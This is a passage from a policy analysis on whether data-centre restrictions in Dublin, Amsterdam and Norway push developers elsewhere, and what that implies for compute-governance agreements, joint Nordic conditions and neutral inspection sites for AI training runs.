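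However, Bisnow reports that Amazon got permission for three data centres in north Dublin, three years after the local council first approved them. The company must buy at least as much renewable power as they use. So a large developer was prepared to wait years and accept a costly condition to build where it wanted.

An Irish industry group, which had an interest in looser rules, said in 2024 that uncertainty was "already driving investment to other European markets" (The Irish Times' *Data centre restrictions driving investment to other countries says industry group*). Whelan mentions growing competition from the Nordic countries, but that doesn't show that any particular project moved there from Dublin.

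Amsterdam provides even less evidence. The city and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer stopped new data centres for a year in 2019, and in 2022 the Dutch government restricted the largest ones to two areas in the north. A developer who wanted a huge site could therefore go there without leaving the Netherlands.

The threat of relocation can influence governments even if no operator moves. Business Post's *Eirgrid U-turn on data centres after IDA chief intervenes* reports that EirGrid softened its Dublin plan and promised to consider applications case by case after the head of Ireland's investment agency stepped in.

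### What siting forecasts say

In a study of how grid congestion could change where Europe's data centres go, the energy think tank Ember expects half of the region's capacity to be outside the five main hubs (Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin) by 2035, according to Reuters' *Poor grid planning could shift Europe's data centre geography, report says* (2025). Demand from data centres is projected to grow by up to 110% in the Nordic countries and southern Europe by 2030, against 55% in the old hubs (BeBeez's *Nordics and southern Europe to see 110% data center demand growth* (2025)). But the hubs start from a larger base. A market half the size of Dublin's would have to grow by 110% to add as much capacity as Dublin would by growing 55%.

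These are forecasts, not measurements of projects that moved. Ember's *Grids for data centres* mostly uses data from the market analysts ICIS, because Europe lacks good official statistics on data centres. Some of the northern growth would probably have happened without restrictions in Dublin, since companies can train AI models far from their users.

Elisabeth Cremona, who led the study, says grid availability now matters more to big companies than price. Her comment appears in *AI Has an Energy Problem. The Nordics Offer a Solution*, published by EQT, an investment firm that owns part of a Nordic fibre network, but it fits the earlier estimate of what a month's delay costs. Chen and colleagues project that Ireland will be one of the biggest hubs in 2030, despite its restrictions. Measuring relocation properly would require following individual projects before and after a rule changed and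 comparing them with similar projects that it didn't affect.

### Norway since the pause

On 9 November, the day Statnett paused new reservations, Reynir Jóhannesson of the Norwegian data centre association warned that companies would build abroad if the measures hurt the industry. In Digi.no's *Dobbel datasenterbrems vekker reaksjoner* (2026), he also complained that the government had done nothing to clear the grid queue, whereas Poland had cut its own by 90% in a few months by making applicants put money down. Abelia, a business association, objected to retroactive rules and said they could damage Norway's reputation as a safe place to invest.

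Bergen's business council supported the measures but asked the government to settle the new rules quickly (Nilsen (2026), in *Støttar datasentergrepa, men åtvarar mot langvarig investeringsuvisse*). Before the pause, the head of Skygard, a Norwegian-owned data-centre company, said he welcomed regulation but warned that a freeze would hit Norwegian-owned companies hardest (Resvoll (2026), in *Datasenter-toppene advarer mot frys*).

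Companies' actions since then are harder to interpret. The Icelandic company atNorth gave up Norwegian reservations of 50, 46 and 30 MW. It said connecting to the grid took too long, according to Sævold (2026), in *Dropper flere datasenterplaner i Norge*, though the decision might look like a response to the pause. It still plans a 120 MW site north of Stavanger that could grow to 350 MW. Microsoft turned down an option to more than double one of its contracts with Nscale, but Seglsten (2026), in *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt*, reported this four days before the pause began.

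However, on 2 December Nscale took the option on the Bjerkreim project, whose place in the queue is worthless unless Norway starts granting capacity again. An option is much cheaper than a building, but Nscale probably wouldn't want one if it expected to leave Norway.

Four weeks is too short to judge whether Norway's pause on grid connections is moving data centres elsewhere. The IT veteran Haakon Bryhni called the pause "an eternity" in the AI industry (Sævold (2026), in *Forvirret av datasenter-frysen?*), and some developers may already be looking abroad without announcing it. But other European countries aren't obviously easier. Denmark's grid operator paused new connections in March, with requests for 60 GW, including 14 GW for data centres (Tom's Hardware's *Denmark presses pause on new data center grid connections*). Portugal makes operators invest in new renewable power, according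 to InternetUA's *У Норвегії призупиняють доступ до електромережі для нових центрів обробки даних* (2026). InternetUA also reports that Norway's pause doesn't stop a data centre from generating its own electricity with gas.

Finland may gain the most. *Nordic countries are rethinking how data centres get power* (Pedersen, 2026) cites an estimate published by the Finnish industry association that data centres could grow from 2–3% of the country's electricity use to 12–19%. More than 80% of surveyed executives at large companies in Finland wanted energy policy to treat data centres and traditional industry equally.

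Norway could also lose some projects without much harm. Companies have reserved about five times the capacity of the data centres now connected, and Norway's News in English reports that the industry has created disappointingly few jobs. However, much of the reserved capacity will never be built. If developers built only a quarter of it, that would be about 1 GW, and losing half of that would be noticeable.

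### Why AI rules could have a different effect

A developer that has to report training runs can still open its data centre on time and do nearly everything it planned, while one without electricity can't open at all. In that respect, a reporting rule gives companies much less reason to leave than the restrictions in Dublin or Norway.

But the companies under an AI rule may find it easier to leave. Dublin mostly hosts ordinary cloud services, which benefit from being near customers and other data centres, while a training cluster can be almost anywhere. AI companies may also care more about secrecy than about the cost of complying. One that is willing to buy renewable power might refuse to let a foreign regulator see how it trains its models.

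Some rules still apply to a company after it moves. For instance, a developer can't avoid the EU's AI Act by leaving Finland if it still sells the model in Europe. But it can avoid a rule that applies only to training runs in Norway by training elsewhere.

A country that drove developers away probably wouldn't reduce the world's compute. Europe 2031 argues that chipmakers are already producing at close to full capacity, so hosting more compute in Europe would mainly change where the chips go. By the same reasoning, if Norway turned developers away, most of the chips should go to other countries.

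### Who would have to join a compute agreement?

If enough countries adopted the same rules, moving clusters would no longer help operators avoid them. Suppose governments wanted an agreement that covered 90% of frontier compute. The available national figures cover all AI compute, so an estimate of how many countries would need to join has to use those instead.

By location, the United States has about 72%, China 10% and everyone else 18%. The study of 775 data-centre projects suggests that American companies run between 48% and 75% of that 18%, depending on who runs the projects with no known operator. If American companies also run everything in the United States, and Chinese companies run everything in China, then the United States' share by the operator's home country is between 72 + (0.48 × 18) and 72 + (0.75 × 18), or 81–86%.

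| Who joins | Share by host country | Share by operator's home country |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 81–86% |
| United States and China | 82% | 91–96% |
| United States, China and the Nordic countries | 84–86% | Barely any higher |
| United States, China and all of Europe | 85–87% | Slightly higher |
| Everyone except China | 90% | 90% |
| Everyone except the United States | 28% | 14–19% |

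The United States and China can reach 90% by themselves if governments count by operator, but they fall eight percentage points short if governments count by host country. Europe can't provide that much, so countries such as Japan, Malaysia or the Gulf states would have to join too.

These results change a lot with small differences in the data. The United States had 78% of the chips shipped in the first half of 2026. If it had the same share of all compute and China still had 10%, the Nordic countries' 2–4% would be just enough to reach 90%. But the AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China have 98% together, in which case the northern countries would not be needed to reach 90%.

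By the table's calculation, an agreement without China would need every other country to join, so Iceland could block it as easily as Japan. But Europe 2031 puts China's share at 11% when measured by power and only about 5% when measured in H100 equivalents. On the lower figure, the other countries have 95%, and the total would still be at least 90% if all the Nordic countries refused.

The northern countries lose most of their weight when governments count by operator, because foreign companies run most of the AI chips there.

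| Site | Host country | Operator's home country |
|---|---|---|
| Øvrebø | Norway | United States (CoreWeave) |
| Kvandal | Norway | Britain (Nscale), or the United States if Microsoft counts |
| Hamina | Finland | United States (Google) |
| Mäntsälä and Lappeenranta | Finland | Netherlands (Nebius) |
| Borlänge | Sweden | Sweden (EcoDataCenter), though the tenant is French |
| Keflavik and Blönduós | Iceland | Probably Britain (Nscale) |
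| Two announced Canadian projects | Canada | Unclear |

Counting data centres by their operator's home country would therefore make Britain and the Netherlands more important to overseeing the northern sites than Norway and Finland. The Borlänge site would still count as Swedish only if EcoDataCenter were treated as its operator, even though Mistral decides what the chips compute.

*Europe 2031* forecasts that a little under 70% of the world's compute will be located in the United States by 2031, and about 15% in China. Adding all of Europe would bring the total to almost 90%. If built in full, Canada's two big projects would make up about 1% of the world total, about twice Norway's share.

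An agreement covering 90% of the world's AI computing power might still not be enough. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world has around 30 million H100 equivalents (H100e), so the tenth left out would be about 3 million, twice the size of Colossus 2. If one company had all of it, it could finish a run of 10²⁶ calculations in about 14 hours at a third of peak speed. An agreement would therefore need to cover a high percentage of chips and also stop outsiders from gathering the rest in one place. Spreading training over many smaller sites would weaken any rule that applies to individual sites, regardless of who joined the agreement.

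### Using data centres as bargaining power

Middle powers (countries with some influence but far less than the United States or China) could try to use the data centres they host as leverage. Europe 2031 argues that foreign companies and governments would hesitate to restrict AI access for a continent that owned a meaningful share of the world's compute. In its optimistic scenario, Europe has 15% of that compute by 2031.

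Norway couldn't do much of this alone. Fifteen percent of the world total in Europe 2031 would be about 56 GW, more than twice Norway's peak electricity use. Norway also wouldn't own the data centres it hosted. After the US order to Anthropic in June, it couldn't have restored access to the models by threatening a building that belonged to a different company.

Supporters could reply that Norway doesn't need a large share of world compute to bargain with one company. Microsoft has committed $6.2 billion to Narvik, and neither it nor Nscale could quickly replace the site. That leverage might get Norwegian researchers some computing time or Nkom a list of final customers, but it wouldn't change American AI policy.

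### Joint conditions in the north

The northern countries would have more bargaining power if developers couldn't play them off against each other. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made the general argument when he urged middle powers to act together at Davos in January 2026. For data centres, this could mean Norway, Sweden, Finland, Iceland and Canada all asking for the same information, such as the number of chips, the final customers and any very large training runs.

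They already agree on some of the politics. Four of them signed the September call for stronger international control of frontier AI. Joint conditions would also be convenient for companies like Nscale, which could prepare one report for both Norway and Iceland.

Cold-climate countries compete for data centre investment. If Norway tightened its rules first, Finland could attract projects by delaying its own. Finland and Sweden have to follow EU law, which limits the extra rules they can place on AI developers, and Norway and Iceland have similar obligations through the EEA. Canada depends heavily on trade with the United States and might avoid rules that the US government would oppose.

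Even if all five agreed, a developer could still go to Texas, so the conditions would have to be light enough that leaving wasn't worth it. The easiest way to start would be to ask for the customer information that companies already collect for Nvidia or the US government. Stricter rules, such as limits on training, would need the United States to join.

### Neutral sites for inspection or shared computing

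A northern country could also offer a site that both the United States and China could inspect. The site could house the trusted cluster that inspectors would need for repeating part of a training run. This cluster wouldn't have to be large. Ten racks of Rubin chips, running at a third of their peak speed and using about 2 MW of IT power, could repeat 1% of a run of 10²⁶ calculations in less than three days.

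Norway has done similar work on nuclear weapons. From 2007 it worked with Britain on ways for inspectors to confirm that a country was dismantling a warhead without learning how it worked. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played the country with nuclear weapons and British officials played the inspectors. AI inspectors have much the same problem, because they need to check a model's training without stealing the model.

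Some people want to go further and share the computing itself. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. A northern country could offer to host it, but a cluster the size of Colossus 2 would need more power than all of Norway's data centres use today. The consortium would also concentrate a dangerous technology in one place. Neither the United States nor China has shown much interest in giving up its own projects.

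China might also doubt that any of these hosts is neutral. Norway, Sweden, Finland, Iceland and Canada are all in NATO, and their best chips come from American companies. If Chinese companies used most of the ten-rack cluster, it would exceed the threshold in November's US export rule, so the chips might need an American licence.

A host doesn't have to be completely neutral, though. Norway helped pay for a reserve of uranium fuel that the International Atomic Energy Agency owns in Kazakhstan, a close partner of Russia. The agency's ownership and agreed rules of access make the arrangement acceptable to countries that wouldn't trust Kazakhstan alone. An AI inspection site could work similarly, with American and Chinese chips side by side and inspectors from both countries watching the equipment. China might still prefer Switzerland or Singapore, and a site this small could go in either.
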